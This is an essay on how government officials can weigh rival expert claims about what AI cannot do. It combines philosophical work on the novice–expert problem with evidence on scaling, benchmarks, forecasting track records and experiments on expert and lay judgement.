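# How policymakers can judge contested technical claims about AI limits

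## When experts disagree about what AI cannot do

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI), buy AI systems and plan for their effects on jobs and security. Much of this work depends on what officials believe AI will be unable to do. A limit claim is a claim that AI, or one way of building it, cannot perform some task, will stop improving, or will not reach a given level by a given date. A legislator who believes that AI systems cannot find security flaws in software, for example, has little reason to fund defences against AI-run attacks. Experts with equally strong qualifications disagree about limit claims.

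At a Harvard panel in September 2026, Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, put the probability of artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can match people across most intellectual work) at zero, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jackson Kernion of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said people and language models differ in experience rather than ability. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Archer and Amodei could both be right, since AI might advance faster than safety research without ever reaching general intelligence. But an official deciding how much to spend preparing for far stronger systems would choose differently depending on whose view of the future they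 trusted.

### Why officials cannot simply check

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls someone a novice if they need the answer to a technical question but cannot rely on their own opinion about it. Novices could in principle study until they became experts, but they lack the time, money or ability to do so before they have to decide. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot establish whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice may be able to, either immediately or later. For most legislators, "This type of model cannot plan ahead" is esoteric. "No AI system will score a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by the end of 2025" is exoteric, because anyone could check it in January 2026.

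Hiring technical staff solves only part of the problem. Companies hold much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for instance, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found most informative. Even with full access, claims about what AI cannot do are hard to verify because results depend heavily on the test examples and on how the tester words the request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarises the evidence for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts, points out that this makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given task.

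An official who waits for experts to agree is still making a choice, because the existing rules stay in force in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Agreement may not come in time, since the same report found little consensus on whether AI progress up to 2030 will stall, continue or accelerate. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) doubts the predictions of imminent superintelligence but knows of no knockdown argument against them, and he thinks the chance that sceptics like him are wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

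### How developers build AI models and measure them

Most current AI systems use a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, with adjustable connection strengths called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Whenever its output is wrong, a training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can confirm as correct. More recently, developers have trained models to produce intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation at the time of use but has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Engineers never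 specify what the finished model will be able to do, so developers and their critics find out by testing it.

Scaling means improving models by training them with more computation and data. Each tenfold increase in training computation tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and this pattern has held while models grew about a millionfold. For the largest models, developers have increased training computation roughly fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these "scaling laws" as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". Researchers inferred them from past models, and they may break down at sizes nobody has tried. They also predict technical scores, not usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved in line with the scaling laws.

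The scores come largely from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to test successive systems. For FrontierMath, mathematicians wrote original problems and kept them unpublished. About a quarter are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. About half need graduate-level knowledge, and the rest are research questions that could take a top mathematician hours or days. The best systems scored under 2% when the benchmark appeared in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about 25% the following year. Scores on many other benchmarks are less trustworthy because developers may have trained a model on the test questions. Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed lengthy human fixes before a real project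 could use it.

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the longest measured horizon on software tasks at about five hours in January 2026 and forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66 because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. Critics dispute how much these figures mean outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's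 figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An official can therefore accept the benchmark trend and still doubt how much of it carries over to office work.

Many disputes about limits arise because people confuse what today's models fail to do with what the method can never do. Language models used to be poor at adding large numbers. Their accuracy jumped once people instructed them to work step by step, rather than climbing gradually as developers built bigger models. A researcher who had tested them without that instruction would have recorded a real failure, but would have been wrong to conclude that such networks cannot do arithmetic. A single test of one model cannot establish a limit of the method, because that requires ruling out success by every model the method could produce, including larger models, models with different training data, and models with better instructions or tools.

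### AI in December 2026

AI systems now settle questions that had defeated mathematicians for generations. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium problems, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). OpenAI wrote its results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and Rubinstein found no errors in his own computer checks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean users certified it as correct the next day in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of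 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The length of software tasks that leading systems complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024, according to Williams. Gains have been slower to appear in work that a computer cannot check automatically, such as choosing a new direction for research.

### Four kinds of limit claim

Some claims about AI limits rest on mathematical proofs that something is impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will stop running. AI systems are computer programs, so the theorem applies to them however much computation developers add. Only a mistake in the proof could overturn the theorem, and computer checking has made such mistakes easier to rule out. The Lean users ran the Riemann proof through several independently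 written checkers, two of which have been proved, assuming standard set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

A policy argument can start from a theorem and still reach a wrong conclusion. Turing's theorem concerns a program that must be right in every case, so it does not rule out an AI system that is right in nearly all the cases that matter to anyone. The Lean users guarded against this kind of mismatch by using two separate tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the accepted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. When someone cites an impossibility proof about AI, an official can ask them whether the proved statement is the one in dispute.

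Other claims about AI limits rest on experiments in which current models fail. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had models design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Another team could refute the finding by getting useful designs from the same models with better instructions or more computing time, or by finding a fault in the scoring. If next year's model succeeds, the finding will be out of date but still true of this year's models.

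A summary written for governments can easily blur the difference between what AI cannot do now and what it will be unable to do in the coming years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, listed mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight among the tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform. The list described AI at that time. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis before the end of 2026, so any official who had read the list as a forecast would have had to reconsider.

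A prediction that a method will stop improving goes further than an experimental result, because it covers models that nobody has built. The best-known example is the prediction that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was about to "hit a wall". Williams cites it as the sort of scepticism that doesn't reckon with how fast AI has progressed. Such a prediction is wrong if the same method keeps improving past the point where the critic expected it to stop, but it is hard to decide what counts as the same method. Developers used to get most of their gains from larger pre-training runs. Since the start of 2025, more and more of the gains have come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, although larger training runs have continued to help. A critic who predicted that returns to pre-training would shrink made a narrower claim than one who predicted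 that AI would stall, and an official has to find out which claim a critic is making. Progress can level off, as it did with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, uses that history to illustrate a scenario it considers plausible, in which AI progress stalls before 2030.

Forecasts that AI will not reach a level by a certain date are the easiest limit claims for a novice to check, because the novice can wait until that date and see whether AI reached the level. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that score in July 2025. One such surprise does not prove that the forecasters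 judged badly, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. It takes many forecasts to see whether things called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, a match that forecasters call calibration. Archer's zero for general intelligence has no date, so it can never be marked correct. Officials can sometimes repair a claim like that by asking for a date and a test.

### What a novice can go on

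Until a forecast falls due, and for most claims about methods and models, the novice has to choose between experts without being able to judge their technical arguments. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might help:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people who know the field, including formal credentials
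- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman does not present the list as complete. Judging how well each source works takes evidence, and the tests below come from experiments, scored forecasts, surveys of experts and past disputes over what AI could do.

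## What philosophers say a non-expert can go by

Goldman was partly answering John Hardwig, who had argued that laypeople trust experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman agrees that novices usually lack those reasons, but thinks they can have their own reasons for believing that an expert has good ones. He imagines a driver resting in a parked car with eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has grounds to believe the descriptions, but loses them on looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded.

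Choosing between two experts who contradict each other is harder. Scientists can judge a rival by checking the rival's other claims against their own knowledge, but novices have no opinions in the field that they trust enough to use. Goldman compares novices to jurors who hear two eyewitnesses disagree. The jurors did not see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. With his five sources of evidence, Goldman tries to find similar checks for intellectual experts.

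Goldman counts someone as an expert in the full sense if they hold many true beliefs about a field and have the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers think of it, even if their own answer to the main question is wrong. Two AI researchers could both know every published result on scaling and still disagree about whether progress will stall, so learning that both know the literature does not help an official choose between them.

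### Arguments the listener cannot follow

Goldman says a listener has direct argumentative justification when they have good grounds for believing an argument's premises and for thinking that the premises support the conclusion. Suppose a critic argues that language models cannot plan ahead because they produce text one small piece at a time. An official can learn that the premise is broadly true without knowing whether it rules out planning. The critic's opponents will deny that it does, and the official can't judge who is right.

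Indirect argumentative justification requires less of the listener. The official infers from how the two experts argue that one knows more, and is therefore more likely to be right. The evidence that one knows more is what Goldman calls dialectical superiority, in which one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other brings, while the other offers none. The official cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but the best explanation of such a lopsided exchange may be that the first expert has more information or better methods. Goldman says this indicator can mislead, and he trusts speed and fluency even less, because a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are.

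Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks coaching does more damage than that. A good coach would train an expert to reply confidently to every objection, even without a real answer. Listeners who cannot judge the content would then see the pattern Goldman describes, in which one side answers everything, so coaching can fake this main sign as well as the weaker ones.

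A German television debate shows how this can happen. In late 2018, when cities were considering bans on diesel cars, the German Society for Pneumology argued from a review of 400 papers that nitrogen oxides harm old and ill people even below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, published a reply with 113 co-signatories, most of them doctors, arguing that if the limit made sense, smokers, who inhale vastly higher concentrations, would die within months. In January 2019 he debated the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a talk show. Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes Köhler as quick, with common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited study after study. Wichmann and Köhler, a hospital director, were both professors, but only Wichmann had done research on the effects of nitrogen oxides.

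Grundmann concludes that novices should give almost no weight to how well someone performs in a debate. If they only count and time the replies, a quack can do as well as a scientist. To count only the good replies, they would need expertise they lack.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman traces the evidence provided by degrees, professional accreditation and research posts back to the judgement of other experts. A university certifies trainees once they have mastered the methods its staff consider fundamental and know what its staff regard as the basic facts. A credential therefore shows that established members of a field found someone's training and beliefs acceptable, so if the field is mistaken, people can earn credentials while learning the same mistakes. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions value credentials highly although the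 science gives little support to their expertise.

The same reasoning limits how much a novice can learn by counting experts. A guru's thousand disciples give a novice no more evidence than the guru does, since they would agree with the guru whether or not the guru was right. American courts have nonetheless relied on the opinion of the field for a century. From 1923 to 1993, under the governing test, courts admitted scientific testimony only if the relevant specialists generally accepted its basis. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of several factors, including peer review and publication, so judges still rely on other experts when they decide what a jury may hear.

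Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. If one of two experts stands to gain from a claim, the other does not, and the novice has nothing else to go on, Goldman says the novice should trust the second expert more. He does not assume that the first is lying, since money can bias a sincere opinion. He cites a comparison of company-funded and nonprofit-funded drug research in which results differed sharply depending on the funder. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for money and recognition may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and a novice who compares their claims will find that they agree.

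### The eclipse and the olympiad medal

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice who cannot assess statements in a field seems unable to tell which of the expert's earlier statements were true. He answers with the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in the year 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, so the prediction was esoteric for that person. On the day itself, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up, without having studied astronomy, so the prediction will be exoteric for them. When someone keeps making predictions of this kind and they keep coming true, a novice can infer that this person has a way of knowing that other people lack.

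One correct prediction could be luck, but many expert questions have so many possible answers that luck is an unlikely explanation. A doctor picks one medicine from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a workable sequence of steps among countless useless ones. Novices can check such results, as patients do when they see whether they recover. Once novices have confirmed a few experts this way, Goldman adds, they have some reason to trust the people those experts trained or recommend.

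The claim that no AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 also went from esoteric to exoteric. A legislator in 2022 could not assess it, because that required judging how fast AI systems would learn to write proofs. After two companies' models reached that score in July 2025, the same legislator could count the failed prediction against anyone who had made it.

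The olympiad is a less clear-cut example than the eclipse. Whether the models would win the medal was a yes-or-no question, so someone who knew nothing could have guessed right. The legislator also could not check the result directly, and had to trust the people who graded the proofs and accept that the models had worked under fair conditions. Someone who predicted the medal has shown some skill at predicting AI's performance in mathematics, but that skill may not carry over to predicting its performance in office work.

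Goldman admits that novices will only occasionally be able to check an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Goldman ends by calling his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

### Anderson's tests for citizens

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson argues that a democracy can base policy on science its voters cannot judge, provided they can tell whom to trust. Her tests of trustworthiness are meant for someone with a high-school education and a web browser who reads the first few results of a search and follows the prominent links.

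The voter first considers expertise, which Anderson ranks in levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree and then scientists from other fields. Above them are scientists who publish regularly in the field, then those whose findings others build on, and finally the leaders whose theories or methods became standard. The weight a voter gives to testimony should rise steeply over these last three levels.

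A voter then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as funding from someone with a stake in the claim, faked data, quotations taken out of context, or repeated misrepresentation of opponents. Anderson also asks whether experts answer to their peers, and marks down those who refuse to share their data or methods without good reason, take their case to the press before putting it to other specialists, or keep repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it.

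A novice can spot the last of these failings without understanding the science. In Anderson's example, a man who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils showing one species turning into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, with hind limbs shrinking and nostrils moving to the top of the head. The man repeats that there are no such fossils, and anyone can see that he has not responded to the list. If he had said that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but he would have given a reply, and Anderson would not fault him on this test.

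Her test is easier to apply than Goldman's, because the novice does not have to decide who is winning the argument. It also catches fewer people, because a competent spokesperson will always say something that sounds relevant. It would still expose a critic who keeps saying that AI cannot do some task but never mentions published cases where it has, or an enthusiast who repeats a failed forecast with a later date and no explanation.

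Finally, the voter checks whether the trustworthy experts agree, using reviews of the literature, surveys of specialists, and statements by scientific academies. Anderson tried all this on climate change, starting from Wikipedia. She found a survey of papers in which 75% endorsed or took for granted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She also found a petition against the consensus with a claimed 31,072 signatories, of whom only about 1,400 said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher. The search was easy, yet in a 2010 poll only half of Americans thought most scientists believed the world was warming. Anderson blames misleading news reports, Americans' habit of living among and talking to people who agree with them, and people's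 tendency to accept experts whose conclusions suit their values.

Climate change was a favourable case for Anderson's tests because the specialists agreed. Where specialists do not yet agree, she advises laypeople to suspend judgement. A citizen can do that for most claims about AI limits, but a ministry setting a budget has to act on some estimate. Her tests can also conflict. Many of the AI researchers who rank highest in expertise work for companies that sell AI, so they gain credibility for expertise and lose it for conflict of interest, and Anderson gives no rule for weighing one against the other.

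### Grundmann's case for relying on science as a whole

Grundmann takes a similar list of signs and discards nearly all of them. Signs of fraud or bias can disqualify an expert, but their absence proves little, since plenty of honest people know nothing about the subject. Teaching skill does not help, because people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy. A prize or a long list of citations reflects past achievement, and some distinguished scientists take up crank theories late in their careers. Peer reviewers accept papers they find important and well argued, including some whose conclusions they reject. Track records work in physics or astronomy, he says, but many disciplines make no predictions, and scientists test many others in laboratories, where laypeople cannot follow the results.

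Grundmann is left with agreement among experts, but to find out what the experts agree on, a layperson must already know who they are. He answers that the layperson can trust science as an institution to select them. When science works well, it admits people with training or talent, stays open to different views and methods, makes its members compete, and rewards rigour. A layperson can therefore treat members of the scientific community as experts of a minimal kind and take the view that most of them share as the best available. This no longer holds if the layperson learns, perhaps from a journalist, that science has stopped working in this way, as it did in the Soviet Union when the state imposed Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity.

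On this account, viewers of the nitrogen oxide debate should have looked both men up and sided with Wichmann, whose opinion the great majority of specialists shared. The example shows that the method is easy to use, but it does not test whether the method finds the truth, because Grundmann uses the majority opinion to decide whom the viewers should have believed.

For claims about AI limits, his ranking of the signs seems to be in the wrong order. He ranks track records low because many fields make no predictions, but a dated claim about a limit is a prediction that the public can often check. He ranks consensus high, but there is none on the AI questions that officials most need answered. It is also hard to say who belongs to the scientific community when much of the leading research happens inside companies and some of the people doing it may not publish what they know. Goldman's preference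 for track records suits this subject better, so the strongest argument against relying on track records matters here.

### When good records mislead

Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, tests the use of past success under conditions far kinder than any official will meet. In her computer simulation, every scientist can see everyone else's complete, correctly scored record. The scientists are trying to work out how often a weighted coin lands heads, and they consider six possible answers: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. In each round, each of them tosses the coin once and revises their beliefs, some more clumsily than others. They also consult the colleagues with the best records so far. The choosiest consult only the top 5% of the community, and the least choosy consult the top half. Each scientist then mixes the two sources:

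new belief = c × (belief after own toss) + (1 − c) × (average belief of the colleagues consulted)

The number c lies between 0 and 1 and differs from one scientist to the next. Someone with c = 1 ignores everybody else.

A scientist's track record is the average score of their predictions of the next coin toss. Huang scores each prediction as 1 minus the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. A scientist who puts the chance of heads at 30% scores 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, if the coin lands heads, and 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, if it lands tails.

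Huang ran 600 simulations, each with 100 rounds, of scientists forming beliefs about coin tosses. When the scientists kept track of one another's records but formed their beliefs alone, the most highly regarded scientists were increasingly the most accurate. When they also learned from the colleagues with the best records, the community became less accurate on average, and a scientist's standing was a much weaker guide to whether they were right. After only a few tosses, some of the best records belong to scientists who have been lucky, and others copy them and spread their errors. Longer records would be more informative, but by the time scientists have them, they believe nearly the same thing, and coin tosses can barely show whether 70% or 72% is the better estimate.

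When the scientists waited until the 51st toss to consult one another, their accuracy improved sharply once they began, although standing again became a poorer guide as their opinions converged. Having half the scientists pick their advisers at random helped less. Huang doubts that real scientists can use either remedy reliably, because many questions offer only a few predictions to score and few researchers would volunteer to consult colleagues with poor records to keep the community diverse.

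Other models give more encouraging results. Huang discusses one by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman in which scientists learn slowly whom to consult, see only the results of the people they have consulted, and can change how many advisers they have. In these networks, unreliable scientists tend to end up listening to reliable ones, who study the world themselves. The danger therefore depends on how fast and how widely people react to early success. Huang is also cautious about applying results from simulated coin tossers to real scientists.

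In the version of Huang's model where scientists form their beliefs alone, scores become a good guide once enough tosses have accumulated, so her result does not show that an outsider who only keeps score will go wrong. The warning applies to officials who use reputation as a shortcut, especially in a field where everyone follows the same few prominent people. If a researcher became famous for one early, correct call about AI and many colleagues then adopted that outlook, a ministry that consulted ten of those colleagues might hear the same opinion ten times. Huang also mentions a distortion that affects scorekeepers directly, though her model leaves it out. A very good scientist who attempts only the hardest questions may have a worse record than a mediocre one who sticks to easy ones.

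### Levy's objection

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman and Anderson have picked the right signs. But he argues that novices can't apply them in the cases where they most need help, because doing so takes expertise they lack.

Consensus counts for more when experts have reached their opinions independently, so opponents of a consensus attribute it to groupthink. This charge is hard to answer because good science involves a lot of dependence. Researchers rely on co-authors whose work they could not repeat, and abandon lines of inquiry because colleagues have given up on them. Judging whether a particular group defers too much requires knowing how its field works. Levy thinks the other signs are similarly hard for a novice to use. Dissenters often have people with impressive credentials on their side, as climate sceptics did when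 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported them. They also point out that mainstream scientists have careers and grants to protect. Levy does not think the interests on each side are equally corrupting, but he thinks a novice who is seriously unsure will struggle to show why.

Levy grants that track records work for simple cases. Drivers can tell whether their new brakes work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing, which they would have to know to judge whether the mechanic was honest. In the disputes that last, people disagree about what counts as success. Studies have linked the recession that began in 2008 to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths across the OECD, while other evidence suggests that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. Levy asks what hope a novice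 has if specialists cannot agree even about deaths, which can be counted. The dispute over METR's time horizons is similar, because everyone can read the graph but people still disagree about whether it measures anything that matters at work.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field relies on their own assessment to judge a question in another. A chemist, however clever, is usually less reliable on economic policy than an economist. Levy argues that a novice who uses signs of expertise, such as credentials, to settle a scientific dispute does something similar with even less preparation. People do use these signs, he says, but only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people they employ, while someone who trusts different institutions will follow the same steps and arrive at different experts. Telling the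 second person to check credentials will not help, because they have already done so.

Levy therefore wants philosophers to stop looking for better instructions for novices and to work on the conditions in which people decide whom to trust. He says buyers faced a similar problem when towns grew too large for them to know every seller. Laws, trade associations and stock exchange rules let them buy from strangers with some confidence. He would like similar arrangements for information, such as ones that help reliable news sources reach more people and lead widely trusted institutions to endorse well-tested claims.

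### How far the objection reaches

In a footnote, Levy concedes that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding the answer, since the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about. This matters more for AI than he suggests, because rival experts often accept the same test scores but disagree about what they imply. An official can ask both sides exactly where they disagree and what future result would change their minds, without knowing who is right.

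Levy also says that if track records could settle a lasting dispute, people would already have used them to do so. That is a fair point about climate science or evolution, where the evidence has been public for decades, but it is much weaker for forecasts. A dispute about what AI will do in 2028 lasts until then because the evidence does not exist yet, and an official who has scored earlier forecasts adds new information to it.

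Anderson thinks people misjudge climate scientists because they do not carry out checks that they could. Levy replies that people on both sides do respond to signs of expertise, and some research supports his view that this is common. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, compare Goldman's list of signs with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess what others tell them. Mercier found that people already consider a speaker's past accuracy, how many others agree, and whether the speaker has a reason to be careful. The overlap suggests that reminding people of Goldman's list will achieve little. But Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo stress that novices differ greatly in how well they judge a message and its source, whereas most of the debate since Goldman has treated novices as if they were all alike.

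A ministry with staff and several months to spare can test experts in ways that a voter watching television cannot. It can remove much of the advantage that quick, polished speakers have by moving the argument into writing. Staff can send each side the other's objections, allow a few weeks for replies, and check whether each reply addresses its objection. Wealthier participants still have an advantage, because a large company can pay a team to draft answers while a university critic writes alone. A missing answer may therefore reflect a lack of time rather than a lack of knowledge.

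A ministry can also build track records for its advisers, whereas a citizen has to rely on the predictions newspapers repeat. It can ask advisers for dated forecasts with probabilities and collect them before the advisers hear one another's, which guards against the copying in Huang's simulation. Her demand for patience is harder to meet, because few forecasts about AI come due before a given decision. A ministry will therefore learn little from a new scoring scheme in its first years and be in nearly the same position as a citizen, but it can start now and use the results for later decisions.

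The kind of advice a ministry asks for also affects how well it can judge its experts. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo report that the philosopher Carlo Martini compared two groups of economists. The US Senate set up the Boskin Commission in 1995 to reconsider how the government measured inflation, an open-ended task that the commission performed once. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee meets regularly to keep inflation near a target that the government sets. Martini finds that outsiders can apply several tests of expertise to the committee but can hardly apply them to the commission. A ministry that convenes a single panel on whether AI will ever match human intelligence will learn little about the quality of its panellists. It will learn more if it asks the same panel every quarter what AI systems will be able to do a year later, because it can check those forecasts.

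Staff and time help policymakers much less with Levy's worries about experts' interests and independence. A government, unlike a citizen, can require experts to disclose who pays them, but it still has to estimate how far the money has shaped their opinions. It can also ask each expert where their evidence came from, but judging whether the experts rely on one another too heavily still takes an insider.

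His central objection also applies when the ministry hires technical staff. They may know enough to judge many claims on their merits, but the minister, still a novice, has to decide whether to trust them. The ministry probably chose them for their degrees and jobs at institutions it already respected, and a talented physicist on the team may be trespassing outside their field when they assess a claim about language models. Hiring people who disagree with one another would at least let the minister see where the advice depends on who gives it.

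A ministry can act on Levy's own remedy in a way a lone citizen cannot, since governments write disclosure rules, fund independent testing and appoint advisory bodies. Levy warns that whoever decides which sources deserve to be heard will be tempted to abuse that power. A ministry already committed to an AI policy also has an interest in how the technical question is answered, and an outsider would be right to count that against its choice of experts.

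## Experiments on choosing and weighting experts

Anderson thinks ordinary people can work out which experts to trust, and Levy doubts it. Researchers have tested parts of this question by asking people for judgements that could later be checked. They have also tested whether a panel's advice improves when its organisers give more weight to members who score well on questions with known answers.

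### Whether experts know who among them is best

For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 professionals from medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science, ecology and related fields. After introductions of about a minute each, participants privately rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to answer questions about their field. They then estimated five to ten quantities the organisers had taken from unpublished experiments, regulators' databases and similar sources.

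Participants largely agreed about who knew most. Higher-rated people tended to have more years of experience, and people's self-ratings closely matched their peers' ratings of them (the correlation was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). But the ratings were a poor guide to whose estimates were most accurate. Across the workshops, correlations between a person's rating and the size of their errors ran from −0.39, where higher-rated people made smaller errors, to 0.22, where they made larger ones. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

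The groups were small, though, and in a workshop of 21 people a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant. In four of the six workshops, the higher-rated people did somewhat better. Reputation therefore looks like a weak guide within a panel, but the study does not show that it is worthless. The organisers also invited only people with relevant training or experience, and Burgman and colleagues accept earlier findings that experts usually estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do.

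A later study of 76 people in natural resource management, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, also found no clear link between accuracy and title, age or type of employer. However, the 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report seemed better calibrated than the 22 who had not.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. In a passage reprinted on Penn State's course page *Expert Judgments*, Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Style of thinking, rather than qualifications, separated the better forecasters from the worse ones. The worse group applied one analytical tool to many subjects and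 more often called outcomes certain or impossible. The better group drew on many sources and often said "maybe". The worse group's long-term predictions in their own fields were the worst calibrated. These findings count slightly, and equally, against anyone who calls artificial general intelligence impossible or inevitable.

Burgman's participants saw one another's estimates, most of them discussed the differences, and everyone then answered again in private. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops. After discussion, the group's average answer was about as good as its most highly rated member's answers, or better. Unlike Huang's simulated scientists, who copied the colleagues with the best records, Burgman's participants saw everybody's estimates, and only after committing to their own. Some of the gain may have come from answering a second time, because nobody answered twice without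 seeing the others' estimates.

### Whether laypeople can judge the claim itself

An official could also try to judge a claim without first deciding which expert to believe. To test whether laypeople can do this, psychologists have asked them to predict which published findings will replicate, meaning that other researchers who repeat the experiment will get the same result.

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave 233 people without a psychology doctorate short, plain descriptions of 27 social-science findings. Other laboratories had repeated the experiments and confirmed 14 of the findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. Participants given only the descriptions correctly predicted whether a finding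 was confirmed 59% of the time. Those also told how strong the original evidence was did so 67% of the time. Predicting that every finding would be confirmed would have been right 52% of the time.

Participants predicted most accurately when they agreed with one another. *Preprint*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by the same researchers, reports that nine of the ten findings most participants expected to replicate did so, and all four they expected to fail failed. Participants were split on the other 13, five of which replicated.

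Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, removed the plain descriptions. They paid 405 online workers to read abstracts and the account of one experiment per paper, without the results sections, from a set of 89 psychology papers. The workers took the task seriously, and 92% of their answers correctly stated the number of participants in the experiment. But their average prediction for each paper was that it would probably replicate, and only 36 did, so the group was right 40% of the time.

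Workers did not predict replication better when they felt they understood a paper. When they said a finding was clear, they gave it a 74% chance of replicating on average, but 32% of those findings replicated. When they had no idea what a study had found, they gave it 61%, and 52% replicated. An official who finds one side's argument about AI easy to follow should not take that as a sign that it is right.

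The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the plain descriptions caused the difference in results. Wang's papers were harder to judge, and researchers who predicted the same replications were only 58% accurate. Many of Hoogeveen's participants were psychology students at the University of Amsterdam, who may understand such material better than the average online worker.

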